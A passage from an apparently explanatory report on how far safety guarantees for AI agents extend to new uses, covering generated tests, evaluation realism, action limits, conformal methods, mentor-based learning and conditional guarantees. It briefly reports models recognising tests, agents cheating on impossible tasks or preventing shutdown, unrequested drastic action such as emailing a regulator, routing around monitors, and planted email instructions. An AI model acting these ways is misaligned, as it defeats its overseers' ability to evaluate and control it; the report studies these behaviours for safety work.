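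GPT-4 also classified the risk of each use under the European Union's AI Act, and the majority view of compliance experts matched its label 94.5% of the time. But the experts saw the label before they answered and agreed only moderately with each other, so Herdel and colleagues suspect that some of them simply accepted GPT-4's answer.

The 96% shows that the model could recall known uses, which is easier than foreseeing new ones. Facial recognition was already well established, and GPT-4's training text probably described most of these uses. Sixteen of the uses did not appear in any of three million scientific papers, but the researchers think the news or social media had probably mentioned them. A harder test would be to ask a model about a technology that appeared after its training, then compare its list with how people went on to use that technology.

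A list like this is still an easy way to fix oversights. Developers said they rarely came across more than half of the uses in their work. But the list does not show how common each use will be, and Herdel and colleagues consider complete coverage practically impossible because each use can occur in so many contexts.

### The distribution a generator defines

A generator produces some tests more often than others, so it defines a probability distribution, G. The model, its instructions, its seeds and its settings determine G. If the retailer draws independent tests from G, it can state a valid bound on the failure rate, but the bound holds only over G. The certificates for tool selection likewise hold only for the process that produced the tools.

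Changing one component can change G a great deal. When Bloom's developers had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The choice of model to play the user also affects scores. In one test, a model instructed to become more and more cheerful scored about six points higher than the ordinary model with most models playing the user, but only one point higher with GPT-5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that absolute scores depend on how many of its 181 seeds could bring out a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

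Generated tests may also not be independent. Bloom can make 50 tests by writing ten scenarios and varying each one four times. If the correlation within each family of five is 0.5, the usual correction divides 50 by 3, so the tests are equivalent to only about 17 independent ones.

Suppose the retailer generates 10,000 independent refund requests, and the assistant handles all of them correctly. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate over G is 0.03%. But the generator's instructions describe "a customer who wants a refund for an order", and every request it writes comes from the person who paid, never from someone who received the order as a gift. The assistant always refunds the person who asks, so when a gift recipient asks, it sends the money to the wrong person.

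If gifts make up 3% of real refund requests, the true failure rate is at least 3%, which is 100 times the bound of 0.03%. Generating a million tests would lower the bound to 0.0003% without changing the true rate. A random sample of 100 real requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one gift.

Even if the generator wrote about gifts once in 100,000 tests, there would still be a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 tests were about gifts.

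### Familiar patterns

The gift example matters more because there is evidence that generators favour familiar cases over unusual ones. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each answered the same open-ended requests 50 times. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models, although one model could have supplied all 50.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this research overstates how alike the answers are, partly because it has no human answers for comparison. But of the 750 metaphors about time that they collected from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest included many other comparisons, so the models were able to produce alternatives.

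Asking for something more original helped only partly. Across 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that had an identifiable idea, and the most effective rewordings reduced this to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not change significantly. If the same is true of tests, asking for "unusual refund requests" would spread the tests more evenly over situations the model already tends to write about, but might not add requests involving gifts.

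In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 customer service tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly tried something else instead of complaining. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

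The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to real customers, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not always better simulators. The gap was smaller for task success. Success rates with the simulator that did best on this measure differed from those with people by an average of about 10 percentage points, while the groups of people differed from each other by about 8. That error may be small enough for comparing two agents, but it is a hundred times the retailer's bound of 0.1%.

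The people in this study were also playing a role. Simulators may imitate some groups of customers less accurately than others. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were particularly poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The usual remedy is to start from more varied seeds. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each family of risks, and a model expanded them into a filtered set of 1,072 tests. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) save a conversation at important points and restart it with different user replies, chosen to take it in a new direction. They found failures more efficiently this way than by running every conversation from the beginning.

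*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests a more systematic approach. The generator first lists sequences of tool calls that a user might trigger and identifies how each could go wrong at the lookup, the action or the final check. It then writes complete tests, with varied users who give the agent more or less freedom to make decisions.

To see whether the generated tests added anything to an existing test set, the researchers turned the failures in that set into safety rules, gave the agent those rules, and counted the generated tests it still failed. When handling email, GPT-4o-mini still failed 56.4% of the tests from the systematic generator and 31.8% of those from a model simply asked for unsafe situations. The systematic generator did better than simple prompting in all 36 combinations of agent and setting. The rates were much lower, at 7% to 13%, for GPT-5, a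 stronger agent.

This is good evidence that structure helps a generator find failures that an older test set missed, but weaker evidence of coverage. As Chen and colleagues added tests, the share of failures that the rules did not prevent rose and then levelled off, which they interpret as a sign of progress towards broader coverage. But any share tends to settle as the sample grows, even if the tests omit a whole kind of case. The share of failures in the retailer's 10,000 refund tests would settle at zero, although none of those tests involves a gift.

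### Shared blind spots

A generator's omissions do the most damage when the tested model has the same gaps. For example, the person who asks for a refund may not be the person who paid. If neither model accounts for this, the generator will not write a test for it and the tested model will not handle it. A judge model with the same gap might not flag the mistake even if a test happened to cover the case.

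Suppose the assistant mishandles ten types of request, and the generator leaves out 10% of all types. If the omissions were unrelated to the assistant's failures, the tests would miss about one of the ten. If the generator tends to omit the types the assistant mishandles, the tests might miss five.

Studies of wrong answers suggest that models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Pairs from the same developer agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

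Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges, using one model's answers to mark another's. The judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

All of this evidence is indirect, since answering a question differs from inventing a test. A model may be able to write a test that it would fail. For example, it could write a test in which a customer returns a gift, but fail to account for that possibility when processing a refund.

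Using generators from several developers is a sensible precaution, and Bloom's political questions show that different models write different tests. The benefit depends on how much their omissions overlap. If the first generator misses five of the ten mishandled types and the second misses four of the same five, adding the second raises the number found from five to six. If the second instead missed half of all types independently of the first, it would be expected to find two or three of the remaining five. None of these studies measured how many additional failures a second developer's generator finds, but the results on shared errors suggest that the gain may shrink as models improve.

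People can also help by supplying facts that the models would not generate on their own. An employee of the retailer who has handled returns in January will know that people return gifts. Once someone has mentioned this, a generator can produce hundreds of tests about gift returns.

### Tests that look like tests

A generated test can cover the right situation and still give misleading results if the tested model detects that it is artificial. In OpenAI's experiments, a model recognised nearly all traditional tests as tests but hardly any replayed conversations. A model invents everything in a generated test, and small inconsistencies can reveal that it is artificial.

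Anthropic tried two remedies in Petri 2.0: a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting, and a set of more detailed seeds. Together they reduced how often Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. However, a model may notice a test without saying so, and Anthropic had no concrete evidence about the effect on unspoken awareness.

Researchers use the realism win rate to measure how realistic tests are. They show a judge model a test transcript and a real one, and ask which is real. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the test transcript. If the judge could not tell them apart, the win rate would be 50%.

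In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code to build its tests from. The win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests of whether a coding agent would cheat on an impossible task. In a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate was near zero even with the real material, and reached 19.3% only after the researchers also rewrote the seed. Some situations look like tests however realistic the details are. The judge was suspicious even of real conversations if they involved harmful requests.

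The win rate may overstate realism. Achu Menon found that judges favour whichever transcript comes second, and that the win rate makes transcripts look much more realistic than the same judges' scores for single transcripts do. The difference was 4 to 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 but 28 to 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main judge Kissane and colleagues used.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for making evaluations more realistic. The first uses more computing power on each message. The auditor drafts several versions, and a copy of the tested model criticises them and picks the one that looks most like real use. The second, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real harness for coding agents, with its real instructions and tools, while the auditor still writes the user's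 messages and the tools' results. The two methods used different sets of seeds, so their starting points differ, most of all for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Tested model | Win rate before and after redrafting | Win rate before and after adding a real harness (coding only) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
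| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Using both methods on coding tasks worked better than using either alone, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still pick out the test more than 90% of the time with either method. That does not prove they behave differently in tests. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the tests became more realistic, although they call this result preliminary.

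Making tests more realistic can also change what they test. As Ahlqvist and colleagues increased the redrafting, the auditor followed its seed less closely. Misbehaviour scores rose for three of the models but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the ordinary tests had been drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator when it discovered wrongdoing and could not reach anyone in charge. The more realistic tests hardly ever created that situation. The lower score therefore reflects a change in G at least as much as any change in how GPT-5.5 behaves in a given situation.

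### Comparing generated tests with real uses

A set of tests can be unrepresentative even if every test in it is realistic. Each of the retailer's 10,000 refund requests might pass for a real one, yet the set would still include no requests involving gifts. *ATBench* (2026) is a collection of generated records of agents at work. People rated the records 4.09 out of 5 for realism, but the paper warns against treating their distribution as that of real agents' work. Checks against real distributions are uncommon. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) examined six methods for generating data about agents and found that none explicitly checked whether the data matched a real distribution.

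The retailer can make a partial check before the launch, because its staff already issue refunds. It could draw 300 of their cases at random and look for a generated test of the same type as each one. With gifts at 3% of refunds, about nine of the 300 would have no match, and the retailer could add gifts to the seeds. If every case in a fresh sample of 300 then had a match, the retailer could be 95% confident that at most 1% of the refunds staff handle are of types the generator omits. The result depends on how finely the retailer sorts requests into types, and it doesn't cover requests people will make only to an AI system.

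After the launch, the retailer could repeat the check on the assistant's own refunds. It could also then see where the money went, and 300 correct refunds would put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate without any generated tests. The check would still help with the next tool, because it would show which kinds of request the generator had missed. To learn how much the generator usually misses, the retailer would have to save the generated tests before each launch and compare them with real traffic over many launches.

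## Guarantees that assume no distribution of uses

Every method so far needs a population of uses, taken from past traffic, an expert's weights or a generator. Some guarantees hold without one, for any use or sequence of uses, because of something built into the system. The retailer could limit the assistant's actions, adjust its caution after each error, or make it ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

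### Limits on actions

The payment limit is the simplest example. Since the assistant could split a large payment into small ones, the retailer does better to limit the daily total. Let S be the amount the assistant has already paid out today, a the next payment and B the daily budget. The payment service carries out the payment only if

S + a ≤ B

The total S starts each day at zero and no payment can take it above the budget B, so it stays within the budget for any requests in any order. This claim doesn't require a sample or a confidence level. It also holds if the model changes, because it depends on the payment service and not on the assistant.

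A rule like this can prevent failures that nobody thought of. The retailer's 10,000 generated tests included no gifts, so they never revealed that the assistant refunds gift recipients instead of the people who paid. A payment service that returns money only to the card originally charged would block all of these refunds, even if its programmers had never considered gifts.

The rules also block some legitimate payments. A busy morning can use up the $2,000 daily budget, which blocks refunds for the rest of the day, and a customer whose card has expired has to wait for staff. The budget also doesn't ensure that the payments within it are correct. The assistant could waste the whole $2,000 every day, or $730,000 a year, without breaking the rule.

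The rule may not cover a new tool. If the retailer lets the assistant issue gift cards, the claim about the account stays true, but customers can now receive value that never passes through the payment service. The retailer can guard against this by blocking every new tool until someone has set a limit for it. Blocking new tools is much harder with an agent that can run code, because it can write its own.

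Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. Suppose the assistant may change a delivery address and may resend a lost parcel. A thief who asks for both receives another customer's order, although each action passes its own check. A check that also looks at earlier actions could block resending a parcel within a day of an address change. Dantas and colleagues give a similar example, a rule that an agent must confirm a user's identity before it opens any data. But somebody has to think of each dangerous sequence, or find a rule broad enough to include it.

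Their review also describes a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this result from a single study needs replication. A budget is less vulnerable to this problem because every payment counts towards the same total, whichever route the agent takes. However, a budget can't limit the many harms that have no such total, such as bad advice or a leaked secret.

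### Proofs about outcomes

A payment limit restricts what the assistant does, but the retailer cares more about what happens as a result, such as how much money customers lose. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general way to make claims about outcomes. It adds three components to the AI system:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The retailer's would cover what happens to accounts, orders and customers after each action.
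- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that no customer loses more than $100 because of the assistant.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The resulting claim is that if the world model is accurate, the system meets the specification, or breaks it with probability at most e. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand how the AI system chose it.

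Whether the claim assumes a distribution depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and having the verifier check every behaviour in the set. If the set allows a customer to send any message, the proof covers requests that nobody has imagined. If the model instead assigns probabilities to what customers do, those probabilities play the same role as P and can also go out of date.

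The framework requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. This is hard to do for settings that do not exist yet. A model written before the assistant could issue gift cards might leave out the fact that thieves can resell them, and a flawless proof could then rest on an inaccurate model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

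They do, however, reject the objection that the world is too complex to model. They point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.01%, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of ε, and in a new setting there may be no data to base that estimate on.

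Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument applies better to a deliberate seizure of power than to accidents, since an assistant can misdirect a refund without predicting anything. Even if an AI system can predict the world, people may not be able to inspect its model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate.

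The broadest reply from proponents of world models is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful because outsiders can then challenge them, but it is not evidence that the assumptions will hold after the next launch.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for a version in which the agent keeps refining its world model as it works, in a form that a verifier can analyse. The agent could then detect and correct departures from its specification. The paper presents this as a vision and cites research on parts of it, such as learning models whose errors researchers can measure. The approach is a promising way to keep a model up to date, but the agent can learn from a departure only after it has happened.

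The specification can be wrong too. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues review, language models preserved the meaning of plain-language requirements only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time when translating them into a formal planning language. Even a correct translation may capture only a stand-in for what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm can stop tracking it when a capable system optimises for it. For instance, an assistant that must keep complaints below a limit could do so by making it difficult to complain.

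These problems are smaller when the claim is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues list some nearer-term goals, including computers that provably nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They argue that such results would be valuable even if the more ambitious proposals fail. But the proof for the synthesiser would cover only the pathogens in its specification, so a newly discovered one would require a new specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that attackers have broken systems with formally verified software by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

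### Errors averaged over a long run

A guarantee can also limit the errors over a long sequence of uses without covering each use individually. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) develops such a method for conformal prediction, which produces sets of possible answers.

Suppose the retailer has a program that lists the actions that might be right for each request. If the list contains one action, the assistant carries it out. Otherwise staff decide. An error is a list that omits the right action. The program has a setting α_t, the error rate it aims for at use t, and a lower setting produces longer lists. After each use, the program updates the setting:

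α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1% and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, an error lowers the setting by 0.00495 and a correct list raises it by 0.00005, so one error cancels out 99 correct lists.

If the setting falls below zero, the program lists every possible action and cannot make an error until the setting recovers. If it rises above one, the list is empty and always wrong, which brings the setting back down. The setting therefore never strays more than γ outside the range from zero to one, and this limits how far the errors can depart from the target. For any sequence of T uses,

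|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the initial setting. If that is also 1%, the right-hand side is 199/T. The error rate can then differ from the target by about 2 percentage points after 10,000 uses and by 0.02 after a million.

Nearly all of this allowance is for having too few errors. The setting cannot fall below −γ, so by the same reasoning the number of errors can exceed 1% of uses by at most three. That allows at most 103 errors in 10,000 uses, or 10,003 in a million. The limit holds however uses change, even if an opponent chooses each request to make the program fail.

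However, the guarantee does not control which requests the program gets wrong. Suppose every hundredth request is for a refund, and the program gets all the refunds wrong and everything else right. Each refund request lowers the setting by 0.00495, and the next 99 requests together raise it by the same amount. The error rate is exactly 1%, as guaranteed, even though every refund fails. If refunds make up 2% of traffic, about half of them can fail.

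The retailer could give refunds their own setting. There could then be at most four errors in the first 100 refunds, even without any earlier tests of refunds. This is a strong claim about a new use, but it holds only if somebody recognises refunds as a separate category before the errors occur. Staff may also have to handle most of the early refunds themselves, because the program can meet its target by listing every action.

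A program could meet the 1% target without learning anything, by listing every action for 99 requests and none for the hundredth. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. It adds that the other extensions it covers do not apply when the shift is arbitrary and unknown. The average also counts all errors equally, whether a wrong refund is for $8 or $8,000.

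The update rule also needs a record of every error. If a refund goes to the wrong account and nobody notices, the program records a success and may shorten its lists. If the retailer detects only half the errors, the rule keeps the rate of detected errors at about 1%, but the true rate can be 2%. Detection may be worst for new uses, because staff have not yet learned what failures look like in those uses.

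The bound fails for one kind of novelty, a request that requires an action not represented in the program. The proof assumes that the longest list always contains the right answer. For such a request, even that list is wrong, and these errors can continue indefinitely.

Stock prices suit the method better because the actual outcome is known every day. Gibbs and Candès predicted how much the prices of 12 stocks would fluctuate, aiming to be right 90% of the time. The adaptive method performed well for all 12, while a fixed setting clearly failed for at least four, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

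### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Good average performance is not enough if a single error does irreparable damage. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how an agent can avoid such errors with help from a mentor. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who then shows it what to do before any harm occurs.

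Let μ_t be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through T steps safely is the product

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

In this setting, regret is the mentor's product (the probability of getting through safely) minus the agent's. If the mentor's is 99% and the agent's is 97%, the regret is two percentage points. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

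Plaut and colleagues first prove that asking for help is not enough in general. If the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks towards zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess may be only slightly dangerous, but the risks add up. If each carries a 0.001% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one over 500,000 wrong guesses is about 0.7%.

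The positive result needs further assumptions. One, which they call local generalization, is that advice carries over to similar situations. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. The mentor also has to follow a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows and can learn. One way to satisfy this is a class in which a learner who saw every correct answer would make only a limited number of mistakes, even if an opponent chose the situations. For some broader classes, the theorem instead limits how much more common any group of situations can be than under a uniform distribution. That resembles a limit on the density ratio, so this second version is not entirely free of assumptions about the distribution.

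Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give a method for which both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question approach zero as T grows. The agent mostly follows the policy it has learned. It asks at random now and then to keep learning, and also whenever the nearest relevant answer from the mentor is too far away.

Learning limits the number of mistakes, and the distance threshold limits how much risk each one adds. Suppose L is two percentage points of risk per unit of distance, and the agent acts alone only within 0.01 units of a relevant answer. Each mistake then adds at most 0.02 percentage points of risk, and ten mistakes add at most 0.2.

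The share of questions can fall because each answer also covers nearby situations. If situations vary along a single scale from 0 to 100 and each answer covers one unit, the agent needs about 100 answers to cover the whole scale for one type of action. With two such scales it needs about 10,000 answers, and with ten it needs about 10^20.

This growth makes the theorem much weaker for complex settings. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, and improves the limit on questions. The table shows how both limits grow over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

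| Dimensions along which situations vary | Questions, 2024 result | Questions, 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 (10%) | 32,000 (3%) |
| 2 | 250,000 (25%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| 10 | 720,000 (72%) | 530,000 (53%) |

The 2025 paper acknowledges that, with many dimensions, the number of questions grows only slightly more slowly than the number of steps. It suggests that starting with existing data, instead of learning everything from the mentor, could help considerably.

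The method compares a situation only with those in which the mentor chose the action that the agent now proposes, which is an advantage for new uses. For example, an assistant whose mentor has never shown it a refund would have to ask before issuing its first one, even if nobody had predicted what customers would want refunds for.

An old action with a new effect is more dangerous. Suppose the assistant has always written "refund approved" in a note for staff to check, and the retailer then connects software that issues a refund whenever those words appear. The request and the note look the same as before, so the assistant will not ask unless its measure of distance accounts for the new software.

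The theorem requires the agent to calculate these distances exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. In the CoinRun experiments, one of the best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at each step, and several sophisticated detectors did no better. Plaut explains that asking at random worked only because running to the wall was harmless and gave the agent time to ask.

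*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) analyses an agent with a different trigger. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the best result it expects falls to a set low value, so a danger it fails to foresee would not set off the trigger.

The guarantee also depends on the mentor. The agent does almost as well as the mentor, so the guarantee offers no protection if the mentor would cause a catastrophe too. The retailer's staff already know how to issue refunds, but in a wholly new use they may know no better than the assistant what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a purpose if no mentor exists who is nearly always safe. The mentor's policy must also stay fixed. If a new privacy rule changes the right answer, the agent may keep following old advice because the situation still looks familiar.

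Mentors also have limited time. If the assistant asks for help on 5% of a million requests and each answer takes three minutes, staff will spend 2,500 hours answering. Plaut accepts that this can become impractical, but argues that nobody should deploy agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision.

When no mentor is available, the agent can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves that this can work if the agent explores cautiously outwards from familiar situations. The result assumes that situations come independently from one fixed distribution, but a product launch would change that distribution. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, the agent has no safe place to begin exploring, and no method can succeed.

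### Whether language-model agents stop or ask

Tests on language models so far measure whether agents stop or ask at sensible times, which is much less than the theorem requires. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) let agents quit any of 144 simulated tool-use tasks. Quitting ended the task immediately. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

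Across 12 models, telling the agent that it could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Detailed instructions to quit when it could not rule out harm or lacked information raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, Plaut, one of the researchers, acknowledges that the experiment did not separate the effect of the option to quit from that of the reminder to be careful. An average score also does not give a failure rate.

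*The Oversight Game* (2025) used tasks from the same source to train two models together. One chose whether to act or ask, and the other played a human supervisor, choosing whether to trust or oversee the first. The experiment therefore did not test whether real staff would notice a problem or know the right answer.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents know when to ask, using programming and database tasks that are each missing three to five pieces of information. The agent has to discover each gap as it works and ask a separate question about it. The score combines the share of gaps the agent asks about with the share of its questions that are useful. An agent that found all four gaps in a task but asked 40 questions, only four of them useful, would score about 18% under the usual formula for combining the two shares.

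Training on this score improved both shares and increased the number of tasks that agents completed, so agents can learn to ask better questions. But this learning requires the agent to cooperate, and Plaut concedes that an agent with bad aims would probably hide its uncertainty. He intends the approach as part of training agents to have good aims, not as a way to catch agents with bad ones. The benchmark also depends on people who know in advance what information is missing. In a new use, the retailer might not know which questions the assistant had failed to ask.

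## Guarantees with stated conditions and renewal

Every guarantee in the previous section depends on something staying the same, such as the mentor's policy. A conditional guarantee lists such dependencies as conditions that somebody can check:

> While conditions A₁ to Aₙ hold, a use drawn from P fails with probability at most e, with confidence 1 − d.

If a condition fails, the guarantee lapses until somebody tests the system again. The person writing the guarantee doesn't have to predict a new use, as long as that use breaks a condition and somebody notices. If the retailer's first guarantee had included the condition "the assistant has no tools", it would have lapsed on the day the retailer connected the payment system, even if nobody had thought of refunds when writing it.

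Some new uses do not break any condition on the assistant's tools or permissions. For example, a new tariff could make customs questions 500 times as common while the assistant's tools and permissions stay the same. Detecting that change requires a condition on the uses themselves, such as a limit on how much more common any type of question may become.

### A coding agent gets an email connector

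Suppose a company uses an agent to fix bugs in its software. In March the company draws 3,000 tasks at random from those its engineers submitted over the winter. The agent completes them all without destroying data or revealing a password to an outsider. The company states, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of such tasks will lead to either failure as long as seven conditions hold. In June it adds a connector that lets the agent read and reply to customers' emailed bug reports.

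| Condition | How the company checks it | After the email connector |
|---|---|---|
| A1. The model, instructions and harness are the tested versions | Compares digital fingerprints before each task | Fails |
| A2. The agent can only read files, edit files and run tests | The harness rejects any other tool call | Fails |
| A3. The agent can change only the project it is working on | Access rights on the server | Holds |
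| A4. The agent cannot reach any network outside the company | Tries to connect from inside before each task | Fails |
| A5. A person approves every irreversible step | Compares approvals with actions | Holds only if a person approves every email |
| A6. Tasks come from the company's engineers, in roughly the tested mix | Sorts a sample each week | Fails |
| A7. The date is no later than 30 September | Calendar | Holds |

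The failed conditions show what to test again. Because the harness has changed, the agent may behave differently even on old tasks, so the company has to repeat a sample of them. It also needs tests that begin with an email, including emails with planted instructions, since such instructions often worked against agents in OpenClaw. Some tests should combine old and new abilities, because an agent that finds a password in the code can now send it to someone. The company does not have to repeat its checks of the server's access rights, because the connector does not change them.

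A more limited connector would break fewer conditions. If it only copied emails into the task list, the agent would gain no new tools and no route to the outside. A2, A4 and A5 would still hold, and the company would mainly have to test the new kind of task.

A condition can also be met without providing the protection it was meant to provide. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful irreversible step in 1% of tasks and reviewers stop 90% of these steps, which leaves a failure rate of 0.1%. If the number of requests then triples and hurried reviewers stop only half of the harmful steps, the failure rate rises to 0.5%, even though every step still needs a person's approval. A better condition would set a minimum share of harmful steps that reviewers must stop, which the company could measure by occasionally inserting a harmful step.

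The expiry date limits how long a change can go unexamined if no other condition mentions it, but the company still has to look for such changes when it renews the guarantee.

### Linking one guarantee to the next

Engineers call a promise of this form an assume-guarantee contract. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of three such contracts for agents based on language models. Each layer guarantees something with a stated probability, and the next layer takes that guarantee as its assumption.

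Their example is a care robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules, such as not disturbing anyone during rest periods. The operational layer then checks whether the robot is approved to act in the present situation. It cancels the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. While the robot moves, the functional layer prevents collisions and limits the force of its arm. When it finds rearranged furniture in Room 18, the layer reports this so that the plan can change.

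The operational layer also sets the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use and how long it may work before a checkpoint. This layer would hold most of the coding agent's conditions. If the situation falls outside the approved range, the guarantees of the later steps no longer apply, and the system restricts the plan or hands control to a person.

If the three layers deliver their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

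probability that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers works 99.9% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 99.7% of the time. If each layer works only 95% of the time, that lower bound falls to 85%. These bounds hold even if the layers do not fail independently.

Estimating the three probabilities is harder. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that standard statistical methods do not directly apply, because each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones. If the developer replaces the model, the contracts keep their form, but someone has to estimate every probability again from new runs. And if one model underlies several layers, a single flaw can defeat them all.

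A strict assume-guarantee contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is violated, however slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the violation. That requires measuring how far a situation is from the approved ones, and they say no suitable measure yet exists for the meaning of an agent's plans. The same problem limited the guarantees based on similarity.

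The paper argues that any agent needs at least three layers, because the information needed for each check arrives at a different time. This is convincing for a robot, but less so for an agent that only edits code and has no moving arm to control. The proposal is also a sketch that has not been tested experimentally, and it covers only single agents. Bensalem and colleagues say groups of agents would need a further layer to trace each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it.

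### Safety cases as conditional guarantees

Safety cases put conditions like these into a wider argument. Industries such as energy and transport adopted them after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics said fixed design rules did not make companies examine the safety of their own systems. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe. The developer has to argue that it is safe, a reviewer examines the argument, and a board or regulator decides.

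In their sample case, they argue that an advanced model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. An argument from inability is useful for uses that do not exist yet because it does not depend on what people ask the model to do. But it does depend on the model's capabilities, which may increase after release, so the sample case includes a safety margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for further training above a stated amount. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

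This renewal rule is sensible, but it depends on the developer knowing when the margin is used up. If outsiders build a better harness and keep it private, the safety case may lapse without the developer knowing. Buhl and colleagues also report the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

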